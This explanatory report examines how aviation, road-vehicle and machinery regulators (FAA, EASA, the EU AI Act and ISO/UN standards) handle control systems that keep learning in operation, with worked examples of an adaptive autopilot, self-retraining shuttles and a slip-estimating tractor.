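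For learning AI, the FAA writes that "it is not possible to qualify each version", so the assurance has to address the learning itself. It says a developer might build this assurance into the operating environment, for example by flying only where a bad update could do little harm, or into the learning process, which would have to check its own updates. A check might reject any new gain outside a verified range, or any update based on data from a faulty sensor.

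The FAA warns that a system that learns in flight may learn something inaccurate, or something true only of the conditions it has just met, and so become less safe than it was originally. It calls learning systems an ongoing research topic and says they may need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring of their performance or recurrent certification. Recurrent certification would be a big change, because the authority normally certifies an aircraft type once and then reviews modifications and problems in service. Even if a controller had to be recertified every six months, the authority would still need to decide what the controller may do between certifications.

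The roadmap is a plan and does not create legal requirements. The FAA intends to update it as companies gain experience. In the meantime, the agency handles AI in avionics through issue papers, in which it and an applicant settle questions that the general guidance doesn't cover. An applicant with a learning controller could therefore request an issue paper, but would have to propose most of the solution itself.

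### The draft standard ARP6983/ED-324

Industry has spent seven years on a standard to address the gap in traceability. SAE International, which publishes ARP4754, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics standards, formed a joint committee in 2019. SAE numbers the committee's draft ARP6983, and EUROCAE numbers it ED-324. The committee set out what the first issue would cover in slides for an FAA technical meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

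The draft defines a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more learned models and the data processing they need to run. Developers follow the new process for the constituent and keep using the existing guidelines for everything around it, including the hazard analysis. The new process puts requirements on the training data and on measured performance, since nobody can trace the individual weights. The developer has to decide beforehand how large an error is acceptable and show that the model stays within that limit.

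The committee limited the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before release. It also capped the assurance level at C, so a developer cannot use the standard if the hazard analysis gives a higher level. The slides list "Only supervised offline learning: limits risk by preventing online learning" among the safeguards. They also describe a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This description fits a file of frozen weights, but not a controller that is qualified at take-off and then updates its gains 50 times a second, making 90,000 changes in a half-hour flight.

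In August 2025 the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. It missed that date. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the group next meets on 7 December. A second issue of the standard is supposed to cover more methods, including reinforcement learning. As a first step, the group plans to publish a report by 30 June 2027 on what the standard lacks for that purpose.

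A finished standard for reinforcement learning might still not allow exploration in the air, because reinforcement learning is a way of training that can end before release. The X-62A's agents apparently learned only between flights, so they would count as learned AI in the FAA's terms. A standard could accept such agents and still exclude a simple adaptive autopilot with two changing gains and no reinforcement learning.

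### EASA's limits by assurance level

EASA uses a series of concept papers to tell applicants what to expect before formal rules exist. Issue 02, published in March 2024, classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. A Level 1 system assists a person who decides and acts. A Level 2 system can act automatically while a person oversees it and can override it. A Level 3 system has full authority, and people either monitor it remotely or are not involved.

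These levels are separate from the assurance levels, which depend on the harm a failure could cause. In Issue 02, EASA said it would at first accept supervised learning only in components at assurance level C or below, and unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, only at level D or below. It set these limits because there was little operating experience and nobody had yet worked out how to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. EASA left reinforcement learning to a later issue.

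The amount of testing required also supports a limit around level C. The FAA allows major failures, which correspond to level C, about once in 100,000 flight hours on large aircraft. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that rate at 95% confidence, and Rushby's fleet of 100 aircraft flies that many in a year. The same fleet would need a century to support the rate allowed for hazardous failures, which correspond to level B. A developer who cannot trace behaviour back to requirements has to rely more on measured performance, and above level C the flight hours needed soon become impractical.

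In Issue 02, EASA also wrote that developers should not reduce the level of items inside a machine learning constituent. ARP4754 sometimes allows this common kind of reduction when an independent component protects against an item's errors, and run-time assurance relies on this idea. Taken literally, EASA's rule means that even a very good monitor would not lower a learned controller from level A to level C. To lower the level, the manufacturer would have to change what the controller can do to the aircraft.

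EASA proposes replacing ordinary tracing with "learning assurance", which would require developers to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in a learning process and that the resulting model performs as required on new data. This suits a learning process that has ended. If learning continues in flight, the developer would also have to show that the process will handle errors that haven't happened yet.

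### NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03

On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed rules based on part of this guidance in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA says of the proposal that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers are to train offline and introduce each update through a controlled and documented change. Operators monitor the system in service for falling performance, but any correction is made on the ground, in a new version.

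EASA had planned to put the requirements into a new binding part of aviation law, but had dropped that plan by the time it published the proposal. It chose "detailed specifications" instead, which EASA's *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025) describe as soft law, meaning rules without full binding force. The minutes, from a meeting with national authorities, also show that EASA is issuing special conditions for current AI technology. These are requirements for design features that the existing rules did not foresee. This leaves some room for an unusual application, though EASA's statement on learning during operations suggests that approval is unlikely.

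The comment period closed in March 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (based on explicit rules and logic) and Level 3 automation, which widens the range of training methods and the authority a system may have. These additions do not lift the restriction that EASA described for the NPA, since a policy trained by reinforcement learning can fly with frozen parameters. The table compares the draft standard with EASA's documents.

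| Kind of learning | ARP6983/ED-324, first issue (draft) | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, frozen before release | Up to level C | Up to level C at first |
| Unsupervised, frozen before release | Not covered | Level D only at first |
| Reinforcement learning, frozen before release | Not covered; report on gaps due June 2027 | Deferred in Issue 02, added in proposed Issue 03 |
| Any method, still learning in flight | Excluded | Not permitted, according to EASA's account of NPA 2025-07 |

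### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, explicitly covers systems that keep learning after sale. Article 15 requires developers of such high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the systems' later inputs. A related effect occurred on NASA's F-15, where the pilots' corrections for unwanted roll made the flight data less informative for the network.

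Under Article 43, a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system normally has to put it through a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements. But changes the system later makes through learning "shall not constitute a substantial modification" if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment and technical documentation covered them. A manufacturer could in principle get approval for a range of settings and let the product adjust its settings within that range.

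The AI Act leaves aviation to its own approval system and applies only a few of its articles there. One of them, Article 108, amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main law on aviation safety. It requires the Commission to take Chapter III, Section 2, of the AI Act into account when it writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components. That section, which contains Articles 8 to 15, includes the duty to deal with feedback and requires providers to document any changes determined in advance. The exemption from a new assessment is in Article 43, which belongs to Section 5, so it does not extend to aircraft through Article 108.

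On its page for NPA 2025-07, EASA presents the proposal as its response to Section 2. It told the national authorities that it wanted its own aviation rules so that companies would not have to comply with the broader Act. As a result, an adaptive aircraft controller faces a stricter rule than the Act would apply to some other high-risk products. The Act provides for learning after sale and sets conditions for it, whereas EASA's proposal rules it out for now.

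The link between the AI Act and the Basic Regulation may also widen. It covers airworthiness, drones and air traffic management, and in 2025 EASA was working with the Commission to add other areas, such as continuing airworthiness (keeping aircraft safe after delivery). The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both laws.

European airworthiness rules class each change to an approved design as minor or major. Both kinds need approval, though an approved design organisation can approve many minor changes itself. A manufacturer might argue that moving a gain within an approved range does not change the design, just as a pilot does not change it by adjusting the trim. This is close to the reasoning behind Article 43. The manufacturer would still have to show that every setting in the range is safe and that moving between settings is safe.

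### An adaptive autopilot seeks approval

On a hypothetical passenger turboprop, the elevator loses some of its effect when ice builds up on the tail. The manufacturer designs an autopilot that compensates by adjusting two gains, one for errors in pitch angle and one for pitch rate. A gradient law updates the gains 50 times a second, and projection keeps each between 70% and 130% of its normal value. The pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any time.

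The manufacturer begins with the hazard analysis. If the gains drift to a bad combination, the nose could oscillate hard enough to damage the tail, as it did on the X-15. That failure would be catastrophic, so it calls for level A. Neither the draft standard nor EASA accepts a learned component at that level. Adding a monitor might not help, because EASA has a rule against lowering the level.

So the manufacturer weakens the autopilot's motor. A wrong command can then produce only a mild pitching motion, which the pilot can overpower by hand. If the authority agrees to classify the worst effect as major, the autopilot is at level C, which both the draft standard and EASA accept for supervised learning. In EASA's scheme of authority it would be Level 2, since it acts automatically under the pilot's supervision.

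The gradient law resembles supervised learning because it compares a predicted response with a measured one, but it fails at the next step because it keeps adapting in flight. The first issue of ARP6983 therefore doesn't cover it, EASA's proposal doesn't permit it, and the FAA would treat it as learning AI, for which the agency has described a research problem but no general method. The result would be the same for a network that changed a million weights in flight instead of two numbers.

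The manufacturer could keep the gains fixed during flight and improve them between flights. Aircraft would record how they respond in ice, and engineers would train a new version, test it and submit it for approval. Every authority's documents allow this in principle. But if approval takes three months, the controller can't adapt to ice that forms in ten minutes. The best fixed gains would be a compromise between those that suit a clean tail and those that suit an iced one.

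An alternative is to train a fixed function offline that takes the aircraft's recent response as one of its inputs. If the nose has been moving less than expected for each degree of elevator, the function returns a higher gain. Its parameters don't change in flight, so it is learned AI by the FAA's definition. But the aircraft still adjusts its gain from experience, and that adjustment could go wrong. The MH-96 on the X-15 similarly used a fixed circuit to turn a measured oscillation into a gain.

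The difference between a parameter and an ordinary stored value can be small. Many autopilots add up past errors to find how much steady elevator to apply, and nobody calls this learning. But the total is only added to the command, while an adaptive gain multiplies a measurement and can make a stable loop unstable. An authority that looked only at whether "parameters" change could therefore refuse one design and accept another that behaves almost the same way. A better test would be whether the stored value can change the loop's stability, and over what range.

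This suggests that the manufacturer could also present the two-gain law as conventional adaptive control. EASA wrote in Issue 02 that it is not targeting rule-based algorithms that are already certified. Engineers can trace every line of a gradient law to a requirement, so DO-178C can handle the code. The difficulty is at the system level, where engineers must show that the law itself is safe. The Rohrs example shows how a small lag missing from the model can invalidate such a proof.

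With two bounded gains, though, engineers can check every pair of values in steps of one percentage point. Each gain has 61 possible values, which makes 3,721 pairs. Testing each pair at 200 combinations of speed, altitude and load takes 744,200 stability calculations, or about 12 minutes at a millisecond each. The same check on seven weights, the number in the F-15's pitch network, would take about 20,000 years.

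Even the complete check covers only fixed gains. A control loop can be stable at every fixed setting and still become unstable when the gains change quickly. The manufacturer would also have to limit how fast the gains may change, prove that the loop is stable under that limit, and show that the ice, turbulence and sensor faults encountered in service stay within the proof's assumptions. That work is difficult but well defined, and so far none of the proposed rules gives a manufacturer credit for doing it.

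### The case for caution

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has argued for strict limits on AI generally. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It wants AI certified to the same standards as any other aircraft system, with humans as the only decision-makers.

The black-box objection applies less to bounded adaptation of two slowly changing gains than to a large network. But even simple adaptation can hide a problem from the crew. If the autopilot raises its gains as ice accumulates, the aircraft continues to fly normally while its margin shrinks. The pilot may notice nothing until the gains reach their limits or the autopilot disconnects, and then has to take over an aircraft that suddenly handles badly. A display of how far the gains have moved would help if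 the pilot looks at it and knows what it means. The FAA wants pilots to have a solid understanding of how automation operates and fails, which is harder when the automation's response depends on the last ten minutes of flight.

Differences between aircraft also complicate maintenance and accident investigation. When a manufacturer finds a fault in fixed software, it knows which aircraft have that version. With learning in flight, 500 aircraft might have 500 sets of gains. Investigators would need to know the values at the moment of an accident and how the controller reached them. Two gains are easy to record, since storing both as four-byte numbers 50 times a second takes 1.4 megabytes an hour. Storing a million weights the same way would take 720 gigabytes an hour, unless engineers could safely store less.

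The industry also shows little sign of seeking permission for systems that learn in flight. At its conference in September 2026, EASA presented ten AI systems chosen from 50 submissions. Of the three that Ryan describes, one helps crews compare options, one analyses safety reports and one helps engineers with certification. All three support people who make the decisions. EASA can gain experience with systems like these before it has to judge a controller that rewrites itself. A mistake in an early approval could set the field back.

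A rule against learning in flight also has drawbacks. An autopilot with fixed gains may disconnect in ice that an adaptive one could have handled, and regulators will not discover how often that happens if no adaptive system enters service. EASA said it would revisit its limits on assurance level when it had more experience, but operators cannot collect experience of learning in flight while a rule prohibits it.

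### An earlier route for small drones

The FAA's roadmap offers a partial solution called the safety continuum. Society accepts more risk from experimental flights and drones than from scheduled airlines, so companies can gain experience with those aircraft first. The FAA says level D may be appropriate on a small uncrewed aircraft, even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. On an airliner, the same failure could require level A. The FAA makes this argument for AI in general, but it applies especially to learning in flight, because there is so little experience with it.

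Small drones could quickly provide evidence of how often an adaptive control law fails. A thousand delivery drones, each flying three hours a day, would fly about 1.1 million hours in a year. If none lost control because of its adaptive law, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that the law's failure rate was below 3 per million hours on that drone in those conditions. That is lower than the rate the FAA allows for major failures on large aircraft.

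The number would not transfer to the turboprop, because a quadrotor has no tail that can ice up and responds to commands much faster. Knowledge of the process would transfer, such as which limits on adaptation prevented trouble, how often sensor errors corrupted the learning, and which records investigators needed. An authority could use that knowledge to write requirements for larger aircraft, and would then demand separate evidence that each aircraft met them.

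European law could allow such a trial, because a national authority can authorise a particular drone operation after assessing its risks. The authority could restrict an adaptive drone to an unpopulated area, set limits on its gains and require the operator to report each time the gains reached those limits. The safety case would then rest partly on where the drone flies, which is one of the two approaches the FAA described for learning AI.

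EASA's classification by authority complicates this. A drone with no pilot supervising it would fall under Level 3, the most demanding category, because nobody could disconnect its controller if it malfunctioned, although the drone might weigh two kilograms and fly over empty fields. The turboprop's autopilot would be Level 2 because a pilot can take over, although the aircraft carries passengers. Each classification is reasonable by itself. EASA says it also adjusts its requirements to the safety impact, and EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that proportionality should be a cornerstone of the framework. To make an early route possible, EASA would have to give more weight to how little harm a drone could do than to its level of autonomy.

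*Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for EASA's rulemaking, lists the drone regulations among those EASA intends to amend, so the second proposal is a natural place for an exception. EASA could allow adaptation on small drones at level D, with a fixed update law, a few bounded parameters and a complete record of their values, and keep the prohibition for everything else. Operators could then test adaptation where a failure is least likely to kill someone, without EASA committing to anything on passenger aircraft.

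## Road vehicle rules on learning and software updates

EASA's proposal excludes learning during operation from certified aircraft, but the EU's rules for driverless vehicles may permit it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires a manufacturer to document its data processing "if continuous learning algorithms are implemented". The regulation's list of definitions does not include continuous learning, so the phrase may also cover fleets that only supply data for retraining at the factory. Road rules also depend heavily on identifying, testing and tracking software versions, which becomes difficult if each car changes its own parameters.

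### Faults and insufficiencies

Suppose a car with a learned controller drives through a stop sign. The cause may be a fault, such as a memory error that changed one of the network's weights or a programmer's mistake in the code that runs the network. ISO 26262 covers such faults. Alternatively, the hardware and code may have worked correctly, but the training data may have contained few signs partly covered by snow. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, in which a system works as designed but not well enough. The remedy might be more data, a second sensor, or a narrower operational design domain (the stated conditions, such as weather and place, in which the system is designed to work).

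A car that learns on the road can acquire a new insufficiency after release without any part failing. Learning also weakens a common protection against memory faults. Engineers can store a checksum, a number calculated from all the weights, and have the car recalculate it regularly. If the two numbers differ, a weight has changed. Every learning update changes the checksum, so the car has to store a new one. The check can still detect later corruption, but it no longer shows that the weights are the ones engineers tested.

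In December 2024, ISO published the specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which extends both standards to AI. It applies to any AI method and any vehicle function that affects safety, including an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO 21448 does not cover such a controller, because that standard is for functions that depend on awareness of the car's surroundings. ISO considered AI too varied and fast-moving for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable risk, so the specification concentrates on helping developers build an assurance argument, a structured case that a particular system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim.

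Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through such an argument for a network that recognises stop signs. The safety analysis produces three requirements:

- The network must detect a sign in 95% of the camera frames taken within 80 metres of it.
- Where there is no sign, it must avoid a false detection in more than 99% of frames.
- It must place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

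At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds. If the camera takes ten frames a second, the sign appears in 58 frames, and the network may miss it in about three. The 1% limit on false detections would still allow 360 an hour, so the car needs to combine several frames before it brakes. If it waited for three detections in a row and the errors were independent, it would brake for a nonexistent sign about once in 28 hours. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because three consecutive frames may show the same misleading advertisement.

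Engineers can retest a system against numerical requirements like these after retraining it. Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety during operation, including field data, the evaluation of new risks and periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. One of its headings lists "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment", which is the order of steps in offline learning. The specification's published scope does not exclude learning during operation, whereas the first issue of the aviation standard ARP6983 will. However, a car that updated itself would skip re-validation and re-approval, so its manufacturer would need another way to provide the evidence from those steps.

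UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 also deal with change after release. UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of autonomous products, requires developers to keep the safety case up to date. Developers choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption, such as how often the car fails to detect a pedestrian, and revise the case if field data contradict it. ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving systems, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

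### Type approval and UN Regulation 156

In the EU, a manufacturer cannot sell a new type of car until an authority has approved it. Under this system, called type approval, the authority examines documents and tests example vehicles. The cars the manufacturer then builds must match the approved type.

The 2022 EU regulation requires the manufacturer of a driverless vehicle to list every input to the driving system, its working range and its effect on the vehicle's behaviour. The manufacturer must also state how far the system can change each output, such as steering or braking. The authority checks the safety argument and tests the vehicle on a track and in traffic. Simulation can supplement the specified physical tests but not replace them. The manufacturer must have a certified safety management system, meaning documented processes for development, monitoring and correction. The certificate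 lasts at most three years.

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates, and the EU regulation requires driverless vehicles to comply with it. Before sending an update, the manufacturer must determine which vehicles it suits, whether it is safe, and whether it affects anything the authority approved. If the update affects something approved, the manufacturer must return to the authority, which may extend the approval or require more tests. Otherwise, the manufacturer records why the update has no such effect and can send it without a new approval. The vehicle must check that the update is genuine and recover safely if the installation fails.

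A software identification number links the vehicle to its approval. For driverless vehicles, the EU regulation requires a unit's identification to change whenever new software alters its approved function. The vehicle must also record which software was present at each collision, emergency manoeuvre or system failure. At periodic inspections, a tester must be able to check that the software is intact.

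Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, including changes to configuration parameters. A car that adjusts its controller's weights overnight changes parameters but receives no package, so a manufacturer might argue that no update has taken place. An authority could reply that the approved function has still changed, and that the manufacturer must be able to show which software the car is running.

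### UN and EU rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 contains matching technical requirements that countries can put into their own law, including countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

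According to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This could help a learning controller, because a safety case can include an argument about how later versions will arise, while a test result applies only to the version tested. The manufacturer would still need evidence for that argument, which is much the same problem that the maker of an adaptive autopilot faces. Authorities were still working out how to apply the rules, with draft guidance due at a UN session in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

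Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reported in May that the EU will probably add the UN regulation to its own approval system. The EU's AI Act leaves vehicles and aircraft mostly to their own approval laws. The EU's 2022 regulation covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. The EU had approved these vehicles only in small series of at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for approvals in unlimited numbers, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The car may drive at up to 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path.

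This gradual opening resembles the FAA's idea of gaining experience where failures do less harm. A car park would also be a sensible place to try learning during operation, because a car at walking pace can stop in well under a metre. But the 2026 amendment only expands where manufacturers can sell driverless parking, and does not create an easier approval route for cars that change themselves.

### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

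American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a vehicle type before sale. As of March 2026, no federal regulation specifically covered automated driving, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts after a vehicle is on the road. If a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, the manufacturer must report it and fix it free of charge, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. A software recall need not involve a visit to a garage. In May 2025, the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because earlier software could let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers, but it had already installed the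 correction. The recall covered vehicles that had run the faulty software, so Waymo could identify them from its records of software versions.

American law is therefore less of an obstacle at first. A manufacturer would not need federal approval of the learning to release a car that learns overnight, as long as the car still met federal standards. The manufacturer would risk a recall, however, and a regulator that acts only after finding a defect may learn of a bad update from a crash.

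The new UN rules may bring the two systems closer together. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says countries in the global agreement are expected to start incorporating an adopted regulation into national law or explain in writing why they cannot. In July 2026, NHTSA also asked for comments on planned guidance about safety management, safety cases and data monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs gives July 2027 as the closing date for comments.

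### From a difficult manoeuvre to a fleet update

An invented example shows how the rules apply to a change in a learned controller. A company runs 1,000 driverless shuttles in a hilly European city, all with the same software. Each shuttle approaches a junction downhill ten times a day, so the fleet makes 200,000 wet approaches in a month with 20 wet days. It records 240 emergency braking events during these approaches, or 1.2 per 1,000. Nobody is hurt, but passengers fall and cars behind have to brake hard.

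The EU regulation requires the shuttles to record the time, place, reason and software version for each event. Engineers can use that record to decide where to look, but it contains no camera images or wheel speeds, so the company also needs its own more detailed logs. Those logs show that the brakes and sensors worked. The controller had been trained mostly on dry roads and started to brake too late, so the problem was an insufficiency rather than a fault.

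The engineers retrain the controller on some of the wet approaches and keep the rest for testing. They then run the old and new versions through 20,000 recorded scenes in a simulator:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 19,794 | 6 |
| Old version failed | 180 | 20 |

The number of failures falls from 200 to 26, but the new version fails in six scenes that the old one handled. The overall improvement doesn't show how serious these regressions are. The engineers may accept the change if the new version brakes early for a puddle in two of the scenes, but they have to retrain it again if it fails to brake for a cyclist in one.

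Once the regressions are fixed, the company tests the shuttle on a wet track and updates its safety argument. It then has to judge how the change affects the approval. The new controller brakes earlier, which changes the function the authority approved, so the company probably needs the authority's agreement and a new software identification. Correcting the colour of a passenger display would not change the approved function.

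The company then prepares the update. ISO 24089, which iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* summarises, covers choosing the target vehicles, checking the package, approving its release and managing the installation. The company might start with 50 shuttles. If they made 2,500 wet approaches without an emergency braking event, the company could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate was below the old 1.2 per 1,000. This would take five wet days. If the new version caused trouble, the company could reinstall the old one, which it would have kept with its test results.

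### If every shuttle changed overnight

Suppose the company lets each shuttle retrain itself every night on that day's driving. After a year, the fleet has produced 365,000 sets of parameters. Each shuttle is better adapted to its own tyres and route, but several of the steps above no longer work as before.

An inspector was supposed to be able to tell from the software identification number how the vehicle would behave. If all 1,000 shuttles keep one number, it covers 1,000 different controllers. If the number changes with every set of parameters, the company and the authority must handle 365,000 numbers a year, most of which are out of date within a day. As with aircraft that learn in flight, each shuttle would also have to save its parameters every night and link each event to the right set for crash investigators.

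The company could still test each set in simulation. If each of the 20,000 scenes lasts ten seconds and runs at normal speed, testing one shuttle's set takes about 56 hours. Testing the whole fleet in an eight-hour night would take nearly 7,000 parallel simulators, which is expensive but possible. Handling the results would be harder. If each new set has six regressions, engineers would have 6,000 to review every morning. An automatic rule could reject any set with a regression, but it would discard many useful updates and detect only problems that the recorded scenes contained. There would also be no time for track tests.

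A recall becomes harder to limit, because the company can no longer look up which shuttles have a faulty version. If one shuttle learns to ignore cyclists, the company has to find out whether others have too. Comparing their parameters may not settle this, because two networks with very different weights may behave alike, while a small difference in weights may be enough to make one dangerous. The safest response would be to treat the learning rule as the defect, because every shuttle has it, and return the entire fleet to the last approved parameters. This could expand a recall from 50 vehicles to 1,000.

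The company could avoid much of this by collecting the proposed changes at night, combining them into one new version and testing it before sending it to every shuttle. This would be offline learning, even if it happened every day, and it would lose most of the adaptation to individual vehicles. The more often the company released a version that affected the approved function, the more often it would have to involve the authority.

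### Pooled mileage from driverless cars

Even with offline learning, software versions usually change too quickly for any one of them to build up a long record. Waymo has published a comparison of human drivers' crash rates with those of its own cars over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The cars had fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, but the comparison pools all the miles, and Waymo repeatedly updated the software during that time.

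If Waymo had driven equal distances with 20 software versions, a number invented for illustration, each version would have covered 2.8 million miles. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, about two injuries would be expected over that distance. Even zero injuries would therefore be only weak evidence that a version was safer than human drivers, whereas the pooled miles are enough for a useful comparison.

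But the current version drove only the most recent of those miles, and pooling can hide a decline in safety. Suppose ten versions drove equal distances, and the first nine each had one injury crash per million miles while the tenth had three. The pooled rate would be 1.2, only slightly above the earlier rate, although the current rate had tripled. If each version drove 5.67 million miles, the tenth would have about 17 crashes instead of six, and the company would notice only after people had been hurt. If the death rate tripled from one to three per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths over the same distance would rise from 0.06 to 0.17, which the company probably wouldn't detect.

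Pooling miles across software versions has some justification, because the same engineers build each version from the last, run the same regression tests and release it to a few cars first. The miles are then evidence about this process, which stays much the same while the software changes. A company that has released 20 good versions deserves more trust than one that has released none. But judging the process requires counting releases as well as miles, and 20 good releases in a row are still compatible with a bad release rate of almost 14%, at 95% confidence. The regression tests and the limited initial release therefore have to provide much of the evidence for each new version.

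The self-teaching shuttles seem to do better by that count. If none of their 365,000 overnight updates caused a crash, the rule of three would put the rate of bad updates below about one in 120,000. However, each set of parameters would have been in use for only a day, so a set that was dangerous only on ice might never have been used on it. The updates are also not independent, because after the first snowfall of the winter all 1,000 shuttles would learn from the same unusual conditions on the same night and might all make the same mistake the next morning.

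Pooled mileage is also too low to measure the rarest harms. The EU regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a possible target for driverless vehicles, though manufacturers may justify another measure. This is 100 times looser than the aircraft target, but it covers all deaths in operation rather than one kind of failure. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this target, a fleet would have to drive for 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles an hour, that is 750 million miles, 13 times the distance in Waymo's comparison.

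### Narrow adaptation in ordinary cars

Many cars already adjust a few stored values during use. Stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, relies on a sensor that measures how fast the car is turning. The sensor's readings may be off by a small amount that drifts with temperature and age. When the car is standing still, its true rate of turn is zero, so any other reading is an error. If the sensor then shows 0.4 degrees per second, the car stores that value and subtracts it from later readings.

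This adaptation avoids most of the difficulties of the self-teaching shuttle. The correct sensor reading is known whenever the car stops, so the car does not have to try anything risky. Engineers can limit the correction to, say, 3 degrees per second, test the car at both limits, and treat a larger error as a sensor fault. The software and its identification stay the same. An approval can cover the whole range of corrections from the start, because the manufacturer already has to document the working range of each input and its effect on the vehicle.

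An estimate of tyre grip is more useful but also more dangerous. A car travelling at speed v on a level road with a friction coefficient μ needs a braking distance of at least

v²/(2μg)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h, this is 12 metres on a dry road with a coefficient of 0.8 and 33 metres on a slippery one with 0.3. A driverless car that assumed 0.8 on the slippery road would start to brake about 20 metres too late.

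The car also cannot learn the grip limit from ordinary driving. Gentle braking that uses a friction coefficient of 0.2 shows that at least 0.2 is available, but not whether the limit is 0.3 or 0.8. This is the problem of persistent excitation again. To measure the limit, the car would have to brake until the tyres began to slip, which is exploration on a public road. It could do so briefly when the road was empty, but the measurement might no longer hold at the next shaded corner.

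A manufacturer can make the grip estimate safer by having the car lower it at the first sign of slip or freezing temperatures, but raise it only slowly and never above a value that engineers have tested. An estimate that is too low would make the car slower than necessary, which might annoy other drivers, but one that is too high could still cause a crash. The car should therefore also leave a larger gap whenever it has no recent measurement of the grip.

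## Tractors, field robots and European machinery law

A tractor on soft soil can estimate wheel slip during ordinary work because its wheels slip a little all the time, whereas a car has to brake hard to find out how much grip it has left. In the mid-2010s, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium tested a small driverless tractor and trailer that estimated slip this way and replanned its steering five times a second. The EU has since passed a machinery law with a clause on what a machine may change during its "learning phase", although the law excludes most tractors.

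### Estimating slip while driving

Kayacan, Kayacan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in Centralized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, describe one of these experiments, which they had first published in 2014. Their controller used a simple model of the tractor's motion:

forward speed = μv

dθ/dt = μv tan(κδ)/L

Here v is the speed of the wheels, δ is the angle of the front wheels, θ is the tractor's heading and L is the distance between the axles, 1.4 metres. The coefficient μ is the share of the wheel speed that becomes forward motion, and κ is the share of the steering angle that takes effect. A third coefficient is the share of the steering angle at the trailer's joint that takes effect. Without slip, all three equal 1.

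Suppose the wheels point 20 degrees to the left. Without slip, the tractor drives in a circle of radius 3.8 metres. If κ is 0.8, the tractor turns as if the wheels pointed only 16 degrees to the left, and the radius grows to 4.9 metres. A controller that has the value of κ can restore the 3.8-metre radius by steering 25 degrees instead of 20.

No sensor measured the slip. The tractor had satellite receivers accurate to about 2 centimetres on itself and its trailer, and sensors for wheel speed and steering angle. From these the controller worked out the slip by moving horizon estimation, which looks back over a short window of recent measurements and finds the values that explain them best. In simplified form, it minimises

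∫ ‖y − h(x, u, p)‖² dt + ‖p̂ − p‖², with every coefficient in p between 0.25 and 1

where y is what the sensors measured, h is what the model says they should have measured, x is the vehicle's motion, u is the steering, p is the set of slip coefficients and p̂ is the previous estimate. The second term keeps a single noisy window from changing the coefficients too much. The limits are part of the calculation, so the estimator doesn't need parameter projection.

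The researchers expected μ to be about 0.2 on an icy road and set its lower limit at 0.25 for farm work. If μ were 0.2, the model using that limit would predict 25% more movement than the tractor achieved.

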